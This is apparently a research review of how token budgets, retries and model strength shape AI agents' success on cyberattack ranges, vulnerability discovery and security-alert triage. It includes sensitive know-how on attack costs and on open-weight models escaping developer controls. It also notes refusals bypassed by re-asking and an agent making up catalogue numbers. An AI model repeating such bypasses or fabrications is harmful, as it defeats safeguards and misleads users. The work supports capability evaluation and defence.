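| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, where an agent works with tools and builds on its earlier steps, splitting helped a little, and only when each attempt still had at least about a million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting. Three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

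The table may make the short attempts look better than they are compared with the long one. To save money, the test stopped any attempt in which the agent kept submitting equivalent answers, and on four of the five benchmarks nearly all the unsolved attempts ended this way, with tokens left over. As a result, the single long attempt often didn't use its full budget, while ten fresh starts could use more of it.

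Hacking is more like the three tool-based benchmarks, so a security agent would probably gain little from many short attempts. The Last Ones provides more direct evidence, since no model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore have produced no completed attacks.

A large token budget may work better split across several attempts than given to one. *When Agents Slow Down* found that after the first few times an agent's history had been compacted, it improved no faster than a series of fresh attempts. On a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, splitting the budget into three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. In chess, which uses the Elo rating system, a 264-point lead means winning about 82% of the time. If security tasks behave similarly, an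 operator should give each attempt enough tokens to finish with some to spare, then start a new one. For The Last Ones, that could also mean about three attempts per 100 million tokens, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

Testers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI produces such figures by estimating how long each capture-the-flag task would take a person, then fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

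The answer depends heavily on the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports a separate check by Lyptus Research. The last column of the table shows how much each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon on average.

| Model | Success rate | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Horizon multiplied, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
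| Leading models (AISI) | 80% | about 2 hours at 2.5 million | about 14 hours at 50 million | 1.6 |
| One recent model (AISI) | 80% | about 40 minutes at 2.5 million | about 4 hours at 50 million | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (The Decoder) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 1.7 |

Two groups with different success thresholds arrived at similar rates, which makes it unlikely that the effect comes from one set of tasks.

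The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months.

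The 14-hour figure is uncertain. It is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May 2026, when the longest in its collection took a person 12 hours. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few experts had been timed on them. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million cap, its best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

The 2-hour horizon is a fitted average over tasks that vary widely in how hard they are for an AI. Some tasks that take people a long time are easy for agents, and some short ones are hard. The figure therefore doesn't mean that longer tasks are out of reach at a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI found that, at that budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

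Why should a budget change the horizon at all? AISI found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. For each of 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, it took the cheapest successful run by any agent and compared it with the human time. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b

Here a is a constant and b lies between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase makes longer ones feasible.

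If tokens were the only obstacle, this law would predict that doubling the budget makes the longest achievable task 2 to 2.7 times longer, for b between 0.7 and 1.0. The measured increase is only 1.5 to 1.7 times. One reason is that the law describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens, while a horizon requires success 80% or 50% of the time. Another is probably that agents fail on long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

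The law is approximate. Individual tasks lie far from the line, human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, and AISI has looked at only two fields. The data leave out tasks that no agent solved, including any that would need more tokens than the tests allowed, so the law may underestimate the tokens that long tasks need. AISI's rough figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's are useful only as orders of magnitude. They imply roughly a thousandfold increase for 60 times the human time, which doesn't fit the exponent very well. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work, which would shift the whole line down.

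### Attacks on simulated networks

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while the range called The Last Ones tests whether an agent can combine many. The agent must work through several machines, collecting credentials, until it can copy data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

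Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so that failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

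By May, a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. These results are from spring 2026, and models have since completed the harder Zero Energy range.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck, although the first completion of Cooling Tower is also evidence of improvement. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $425, so each completed attack costs roughly $1,400 at three successes in ten and about $700 at six in ten. Neither figure includes the work of getting into the network, which AISI had done for the agent.

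Nobody was defending the two ranges either, and AISI notes that an agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker with no chance of getting caught. RAND, a research institute, ran its own tests of AI attacks and concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that such tests should include active defenders.

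A test can also start every attempt from the same clean state. Wei and colleagues contrast this with targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Most low-compute ways to improve an agent during an attack stop working on these targets. But lasting changes to a target can also help attackers. RAND saw one model build on the progress a different model had already made on a system, which saved time and money.

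Nearly all the tasks have known solutions. Their designers either planted a weakness or copied one from a public record, and Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that such tests are limited by those planted or documented routes. Having a known solution probably makes extra tokens look more productive than they would be elsewhere. An agent that has spent 40 million tokens on a capture-the-flag task without success still has a weakness to find, whereas a well-maintained program may have no flaw within its reach.

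Known solutions can also lead testers to underestimate an agent. Each task in *AgentXploit* has an automatic check for one security outcome, so an agent that finds a different way to do damage gets no credit. Testing on real systems avoids both problems, but Irregular points out that the results then depend on the choice of system, the timing, the operator's set-up and luck. Once someone has disclosed a flaw, finding it is no longer a clean test of the next model.

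## Better models compared with bigger budgets

An operator whose agent keeps failing can give it more tokens or switch to a better model. More tokens can be enough, but only if the weaker model has some chance of completing every necessary step. Whether more tokens are enough affects who can carry out an attack, because anyone with money can buy them, while the few companies that can train a leading model can control who uses it.

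### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike most practice networks, no planted route to the target. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

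The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. Each agent started on a computer that could reach the network, but the agent had no login credentials for the network. The agent's goal was to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research section.

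| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs, excluding a twelfth that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. These results are statistically compatible with true success rates as low as about 74% and 72%, respectively, so the test can't rank the two models by success. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, needing 36% of the time and 39% of the money that GPT-6 Astra needed. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

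Both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It partly answers the objection that agents succeed in tests only because the tests were designed to include a route to success.

However, a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into any outward-facing computers. They had no credentials, but AISI says they in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

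Several other conditions limit what the result means for a real company:

- AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions.
- The protective software ran automatically, but no security team or AI responder acted on what it detected.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026.
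- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems.
- The goal was narrow, so the test didn't measure whether an agent could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage.

Not all of these conditions favoured the agents. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network has less to search but also fewer ways in. The agents had no internet access, and AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved their results. The NCSC called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that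 the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

### What the weaker model's failure means

The Zero Energy results don't establish that no budget could make Sol as good as Astra, though they may suggest it. Thesis9 reports that, according to AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The failures would be much stronger evidence if Sol had stopped making progress long before its runs ended. If it was still making progress at the end, a larger budget might have been enough.

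Other tests suggest that Sol can do some of the same work, but succeeds less often. Irregular compared it with GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish and recover from failures. Sol succeeded 27% of the time and Astra 59%. If every scenario were equally hard, at least one of three independent attempts by Sol would succeed 61% of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt by Astra. Sol would then be cheaper if each of its attempts cost less than a third as much as one of Astra's.

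On Irregular's FrontierCyber tasks, which use real software and hardware, Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" tasks and Astra solved 63%. Sol would need at least seven attempts per task to match Astra's 63%. Both counts, three and seven, are minimums, because retrying helps less when tasks vary in difficulty. Neither model solved any of the hardest tasks, labeled "Elite", so these results can't be used to estimate how many attempts either would need.

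### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues separately measured three ways a newer model can improve on an older one, using AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five attempts, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

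They then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with others, to relate each measure to the model's generation and the task's difficulty. The table gives the results for the security tasks.

| Measure | Effect of a newer generation | How that effect changes as tasks get easier |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (chance that a task is within reach) | +0.488 | −0.760 |
| Reliability (share of attempts that succeed) | +0.218 | −0.977 |
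| Efficiency (logarithm of output tokens needed) | −0.599 | +0.766 |

The first column of numbers shows that newer models improved on all three measures. For efficiency, a negative number is an improvement because it means fewer tokens. Every sign is reversed in the second column, so the improvements were smaller on easier tasks.

The sizes of the coefficients are harder to interpret than their signs because they depend on how the regression scales a generation. For example, +0.488 doesn't mean that each new release makes another 49% of tasks solvable. The efficiency figure also depends on the type of logarithm. If it is a natural logarithm, −0.599 corresponds to 45% fewer output tokens for each unit of generation.

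Comparisons with other fields are easier to interpret. The security tasks showed the largest improvement in efficiency of the six sets of tasks in the analysis, and the second largest in reach, after research-level mathematics. Across all six, McFadyen and colleagues attribute progress mainly to reach and reliability, with uneven gains in efficiency. The efficiency gain on security tasks was similar when they included only tasks that every model could solve, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain it. But they counted only output tokens. Most of the tokens in a long run come from re-reading its history, and a newer model may cost more per token, so the cost of a run may not fall by the same proportion.

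An operator can often make up for an older model's lower efficiency by raising its budget, and for its lower reliability by trying more often. Reach is harder to increase, though part of the gap may be smaller than it looks. Suppose an older model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts is only 8%, so the analysis would usually count the task as beyond its reach. Yet 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. Five attempts are too few to distinguish this task from one the model has no chance of solving, which would require a better model or outside help.

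Better models also get more out of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models started succeeding with fewer tokens, and on the security tasks their scores then rose faster as they used more tokens. An operator who can use 50 million tokens per attempt therefore has more reason to use the best model than one with a smaller budget.

### Trading training for inference

Developers usually make a better model by spending more computation on its training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated how much inference compute could replace it. Saving one factor of ten in training compute costs about 1.4 factors of ten in inference compute:

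increase in inference compute ≈ (reduction in training compute)^1.4

Under this rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

The example behind the estimate uses GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold difference, or 1.16 factors of ten, so the stated 1.4 looks too high for these numbers. Both values fall within the range given earlier by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated that cutting training compute by one factor of ten requires one to two factors of ten more inference compute.

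These figures are also in tokens, and a smaller model usually needs less computation per token. Under a common rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so processing fourteen times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much computation. Many developers depart from that rule, so this ratio varies.

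GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run used 73.1 million tokens. Suppose reasoning tokens could replace training compute at the same rate in hacking as on science questions, and the price and speed per token stayed the same. A model with a tenth of Astra's training compute would then need between 1 billion and 1.8 billion tokens, costing $2,400 to $4,200, and a single continuous run would last nine to 16 days. With a hundredth of the training compute, the cost would rise to between $35,000 and $106,000. A criminal group might be able to pay that, but an attack on a live network also gives defenders more time to notice when it lasts for weeks.

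The weaker model might also stop improving before it matched the stronger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period. With the same number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. The combinations of training and inference compute that reach a given score therefore form a rough L shape. Near the bend, an operator can use less of one and make up for it with more of the other. Along either arm, adding more of one raises the score by almost nothing without more of the other.

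None of this evidence comes from security tasks. Most of it also compares the best models in each group, which differ in age and design as well as in training compute. A curve drawn through different models can flatten because the models that use the most tokens happen to be weaker. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for each model separately, and all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The plateaus on general benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of where an agent would stop improving on a long attack.

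One comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. The larger model generally gained more per token on the harder benchmarks. If security follows the same pattern, a bigger reasoning budget can replace training more easily on routine tasks than on difficult attacks.

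### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker who can't access a leading model can wait for a similar open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI compared two leading open-weight models with older closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It tested them on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, and on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

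| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Progress on The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Same run on Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $85 |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

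AISI says open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Giving every model a larger budget didn't close the gap. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before.

The comparison may slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because AISI made no special effort to get their best performance. AISI also ran them through other providers, so actual costs may differ from the advertised prices.

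A completed attack on The Last Ones cost roughly $700 with the newer version of Mythos Preview. At $1.19 a run, DeepSeek V4-Pro would match that cost if it succeeded once in about 590 runs. Ten runs, the usual number in AISI's comparison, are too few to rule out such a rate, even if none of them completes the attack. But V4-Pro stalled early in the attack, and hundreds of further runs would help only if some of them got past the steps that stopped it.

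AISI can't tell from these runs whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular security skill or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task. The distinction matters to anyone thinking of spending more, because a better scaffold might keep the model on track, but a missing skill probably requires a better model or a person who knows how to do that step.

Open-weight models also free attackers from developer controls that they can't simply pay to avoid. The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users. It can also restrict access to its most capable version, as OpenAI does by offering GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals only to approved security users. Once a model's parameters are public, the developer loses that control, and users can often undo any training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mostly those that involved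 working out how a program functions without its source code, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

The lag may not stay at four to seven months. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the large improvements that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The NCSC, citing AISI's reporting, uses a lag of four to six months and expects open-weight models with security abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

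### What a fixed capability costs later

Prices fall for closed models too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. Part of the drop comes from cheaper tokens, but a newer model may also need fewer of them.

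Suppose a security task costs $10,000 in tokens today, and its cost falls as fast as the cost of a fixed benchmark score, taken here as 13-fold a year. The task would cost $769 after one year and $59 after two. The result depends heavily on the rate, and estimates vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla quotes an earlier Epoch AI estimate of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, and found a median fall of 73-fold in the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. A weighted average was 32,000-fold, or 27-fold after excluding one score level distorted by an unusually expensive early reasoning model.

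| Assumed fall per year | Cost today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | $10,000 | $1,111 | $123 |
| 13-fold | $10,000 | $769 | $59 |
| 27-fold | $10,000 | $370 | $14 |
| 73-fold | $10,000 | $137 | $2 |

It is uncertain whether security tasks follow general benchmarks, but AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models allows a rough check. GLM-5.2 solved tasks for about 40% of what Opus 4.6 had cost, four months after Opus 4.6 came out. At that rate, the cost would fall 15-fold in a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was 45 times cheaper than a model only five months older, and at that rate the cost would fall several thousand-fold in a year. Both comparisons also include only tasks that both models always solved, so they cover the easier tasks.

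For someone who can wait, a price fall this fast is worth more than most budget increases. An attacker with $769 could wait a year for the $10,000 task to become affordable, but the defender could fix the weakness in that time. The estimate applies only to results that some model has already achieved. Before April 2026 no model had completed The Last Ones, so the estimate could not be used to predict when completing it would become affordable.

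## Tests in which extra budget bought little

When a larger budget barely raises success, what to pay for next depends on the reason. The agent may have no way to check its work, or it may lack a fact about its target that no amount of searching is likely to find. The model may be too weak for the task. The larger budget may still be too small, or the agent may not spend it.

On Cybench, the two models in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* gained almost nothing beyond 1 million tokens. But when Kassianik and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on it six months later, a higher spending cap helped a great deal. So the earlier plateau came from the models or their scaffolds, not the tasks.

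### Flaws that break an application's own rules

A business-logic flaw lets a user do something the software supports but that user isn't allowed to do. Graylog, a program for managing logs, had such a flaw. Its users can create access tokens, which are login keys unrelated to the tokens a model reads. A read-only user is allowed to create keys only for their own account. Each request names the account that will own the new key, but the faulty version checked whether the requester could create keys and not whether the named account was theirs. A read-only user could therefore get a key with an administrator's powers.

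Nothing crashes when this happens, and the server sends the same reply as it does to a legitimate request. To recognise the flaw, an agent has to work out that users should only be able to create keys for themselves.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, built a test called AnonVul from 132 such flaws in open-source software, made public between January 2025 and March 2026. They removed product names, version numbers and other clues so that a model couldn't rely on remembering the published flaw. Graylog, for instance, became "operations-console". A hidden monitor in each application recorded whether the agent had achieved the forbidden effect. Six agents each attempted every flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

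Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23.11% of its attempts. The six agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws. Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11.1% to 18.1%.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the limits were holding the agents back by picking ten flaws that none of the six agents had found and allowing 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. They also added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and scheduled 160 runs in total. Eight runs succeeded, on three of the flaws. Safeguards blocked 21 runs, including all 20 by Astra, so the test provides no evidence about Astra, the strongest model.

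Of the 139 runs that went ahead, eight succeeded. Five of the eight finished within the old limits, so another try or a newer model was enough for them. Only three needed the extra allowance, which raised the success rate from 3.6% to 5.8%.

The gain is small, but the agents' usable budget grew by less than the tenfold increase in money suggests. In the main test, the $5 cap had stopped only eight of the 1,353 failed runs. Time was probably the tighter limit, and it only tripled. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so the gain is roughly 1.4 percentage points per doubling, compared with about 3.5 on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's figure also covers its easier tasks, while AnonVul's rerun used only flaws that six agents had already missed. Three runs are too few for a precise comparison, but they fit slow improvement at least as well as no further improvement.

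Judging by the agents' records, they probably wouldn't have found most of the remaining seven flaws with more time alone. On the website software Grav, Sol spent its full hour and $27.62 investigating password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication, and never reached the flaw. On the automation tool n8n, it took 238 turns, tried 10,000 ID numbers in sequence and ran out of time without submitting anything. On XWiki, another web application, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls while cycling through guesses about old vulnerabilities, and made up placeholder catalogue numbers for some of them.

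### What the agents were missing

Yang and colleagues gave each of the 1,353 failed runs in the main test one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not working out who should be denied what | 34.6% | GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea, which hosts code, but missed that a read-only user could fetch an unpublished release |
| Losing control of the test | 24.2% | GLM-5.2 kept querying invented order numbers in a web shop and never created a real order to test |
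| Pursuing the wrong problem | 22.2% | GPT-5.4 reported exposed installation files on a teaching platform, where the flaw let a coordinator read another group's data |
| Misjudging a result | 14.4% | MiniMax M2.5 took a reply as proof of success although its text said "401 Unauthorized" |
| Not using evidence it already had | 4.5% | Kimi K2.6 saw a missing permission check in n8n's source code and never tested it |

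The causes of failure varied a lot between models. Losing control of the test accounted for 56% of Kimi K2.6's failures, and a stronger model would probably avoid many of those. But Opus 4.8, the strongest of the six, didn't work out the rule in 59% of its failures. That looks more like a missing fact than a lack of skill with the tools. The application's designers know the rule, but the agent has to reconstruct it from menus, roles and code.

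Giving agents the product names and versions helped far more than giving them more time. When Yang and colleagues restored these details for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21.3% to 40.8%. Some of this gain came from memory, since the agents drew on knowledge of specific past vulnerabilities in 24% of these runs. But agents can also infer from a name what the software is for and how its parts usually work. Names can mislead them too, and while 64 runs went from failure to success, 17 went from success to failure. The researchers deliberately chose a mix of flaws that agents had often found and flaws they had often missed, so the gain across all 132 might be different.

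Outside a test, the operator nearly always knows the product's name. A company checking its own software could also write down who is allowed to do what, which is the information the agent most often lacked. AnonVul therefore probably underestimates what a well-informed defender could find. It also counts only the flaw its designers had in mind, so the four real defects GPT-5.4 found in Gitea did not count.

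CyberGym is a collection of real flaws in C and C++ programs. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the program, and running the program checks whether it worked, so missing rules can't explain failures there. Lu and Chen examined 200 CyberGym runs, which used 776.6 million tokens in total, and sorted the tokens by what the agent was doing. They also judged what had blocked each of the 67 failed runs, dividing a run equally between obstacles if it had several.

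| Activity | Share of tokens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding the relevant code | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| Working out what would trigger a flaw | 17.3% | 40.3% |
| Everything else | 39.6% | 31.3% |

The agents used most of their tokens to read code, but they most often got stuck working out what input would trigger a flaw. The token shares include history that the agents re-read, so they don't measure new thinking. Only one person judged where the agents got stuck.

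In 38 of the 67 failed runs, the agent never got any feedback from running a test input, although it had a reliable verifier and up to two hours to work. The scaffold probably caused much of this, since 34 of the 38 runs came from the two scaffolds that cut off old history, and none came from the scaffold that solved every task with the same model.

When Lu and Chen added a code-navigation tool to one of the weaker scaffolds, its total cost rose from $21.06 to $58.22, but the number of tasks it solved fell from five to two out of ten. The drop may be due to chance, but the extra $37 didn't help. They then built a tool that records how input reaches a risky operation and what would make that operation unsafe, so that the agent doesn't have to work this out again. On 20 tasks, the tool cut costs by 18% with one agent and 24% with another, and the success rate didn't fall.

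### Attack and defence on one cost scale

Kassianik and colleagues used the same scaffold for attack and defence and measured the cost of both in dollars. The attack tasks came from Cybench and the defence tasks from Boss of the SOC, a contest that the log-analysis company Splunk published in 2017. In the contest, the agent searched recorded logs to answer 31 scored questions about two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. After a wrong answer, it lost points and got a hint. For 23 of the questions, it also received the answers to earlier ones.

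They replayed both sets of runs with a cap of 80 cents instead of $2.10.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 to full cap | Log investigation, $0.80 to full cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% (+18.8) | 91.3% to 93.9% (+2.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% (+10.3) | 73.0% to 73.0% (0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% (+2.6) | 74.1% to 81.0% (+6.9) |

Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents use the extra money. On Cybench, agents explore for longer, run more commands and get more chances to recover from a false start. In the log investigation, they often run further searches after they have already overlooked the important field or skipped a check. Opus 4.8 got the highest score with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored about 21 points lower.

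This explanation is plausible, and it suggests a weakness in the model's judgement. A missing verifier is a less likely cause, because the agents found out when an answer was wrong. But the table doesn't support a general rule that extra budget helps only with attack, since GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, where it had more left to solve.

Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap yielded a gain of 0.9 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. Spending didn't rise with the cap. The full set of runs cost $43.50 with the lower cap and $39.29 with the higher one, or less than 50 cents per question in both cases. A separate limit of 250 messages also stopped eight of the 93 runs under the lower cap and 14 under the higher. The agent seldom used its full budget even under the lower cap, so the test doesn't measure how well it would do if it worked twice as long.

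Another problem is that the contest's answers have been public for years. This is probably partly why GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5% and Opus 4.8 50.0% with no tools and only the question. Claude Fable 5 scored only 14.6%, so models differ greatly in how much they can recall or guess. Recalled answers cost almost nothing, so they raise the score at the smallest budget and leave less for a larger budget to add. Opus 4.8 was also within nine points of the maximum at 80 cents, so it had little room to improve. DeepSeek v4 Flash still had 27 points to gain, so a lack of room can't explain its flat result.

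*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a similar pattern in a related job outside security, tracing faults in computer systems to their cause. Raising a model's reasoning effort added 2 to 4 points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Switching from GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger Sol added 14 to 18 points, with fewer queries. With more effort, the agents looked at the faulty component slightly more often, but they mostly didn't change their answer as a result. A weak model is the best explanation here, because the agents had found the relevant fact but didn't understand what it meant.

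### Alerts and raw logs

Early tests of defensive analysis had already found little benefit from extra reasoning. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, September 2025) tested models on questions about malicious software and reports on attackers. Models that reason at length before answering didn't get the improvement there they get in coding and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suspected that developers hadn't trained them to reason about this kind of material. Those models are now more than a year old, but newer work on alerts suggests that how an agent uses its extra reasoning also matters.

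Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity and had agents triage 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agent saw one alert at a time, searched the surrounding logs and decided whether to dismiss it or pass it to a human analyst. They compared five ways of using the same model:

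- a quick pass with a few searches
- a step-by-step search in which each result guides the next
- several separate investigations followed by a majority vote
- a review by the model of its own decision
- a list of checking questions that the model writes and answers before deciding

All five approaches missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Both kinds of checking introduced more errors than they fixed. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the checking questions corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In both cases the model often only reinterpreted evidence it already had. The agents also treated an empty search as a sign of safety. When their searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.

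The agent had no verifier to show when it had dismissed a real attack, so using more tokens could make it more confident in a mistake. Tsegai and colleagues then built a substitute for a verifier, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a judge weighs the two against the evidence. The judge can ask for more searches, and it requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to an analyst. With the same model, this design cut the share of missed attack alerts to 3.1%, while the share of all alerts passed to analysts rose to 18.4%, from between 8.5% and 14.0%. A small open-weight model did nearly as well in the same design.

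Several agents working in rounds probably use more tokens than a quick pass, so triage may still benefit from a larger budget. The result suggests that the extra tokens have to produce new evidence or an independent challenge.

The 3.1% figure probably won't carry over to a real SOC, though. In this sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the new design. On a real network, harmless traffic can also set off those rules.

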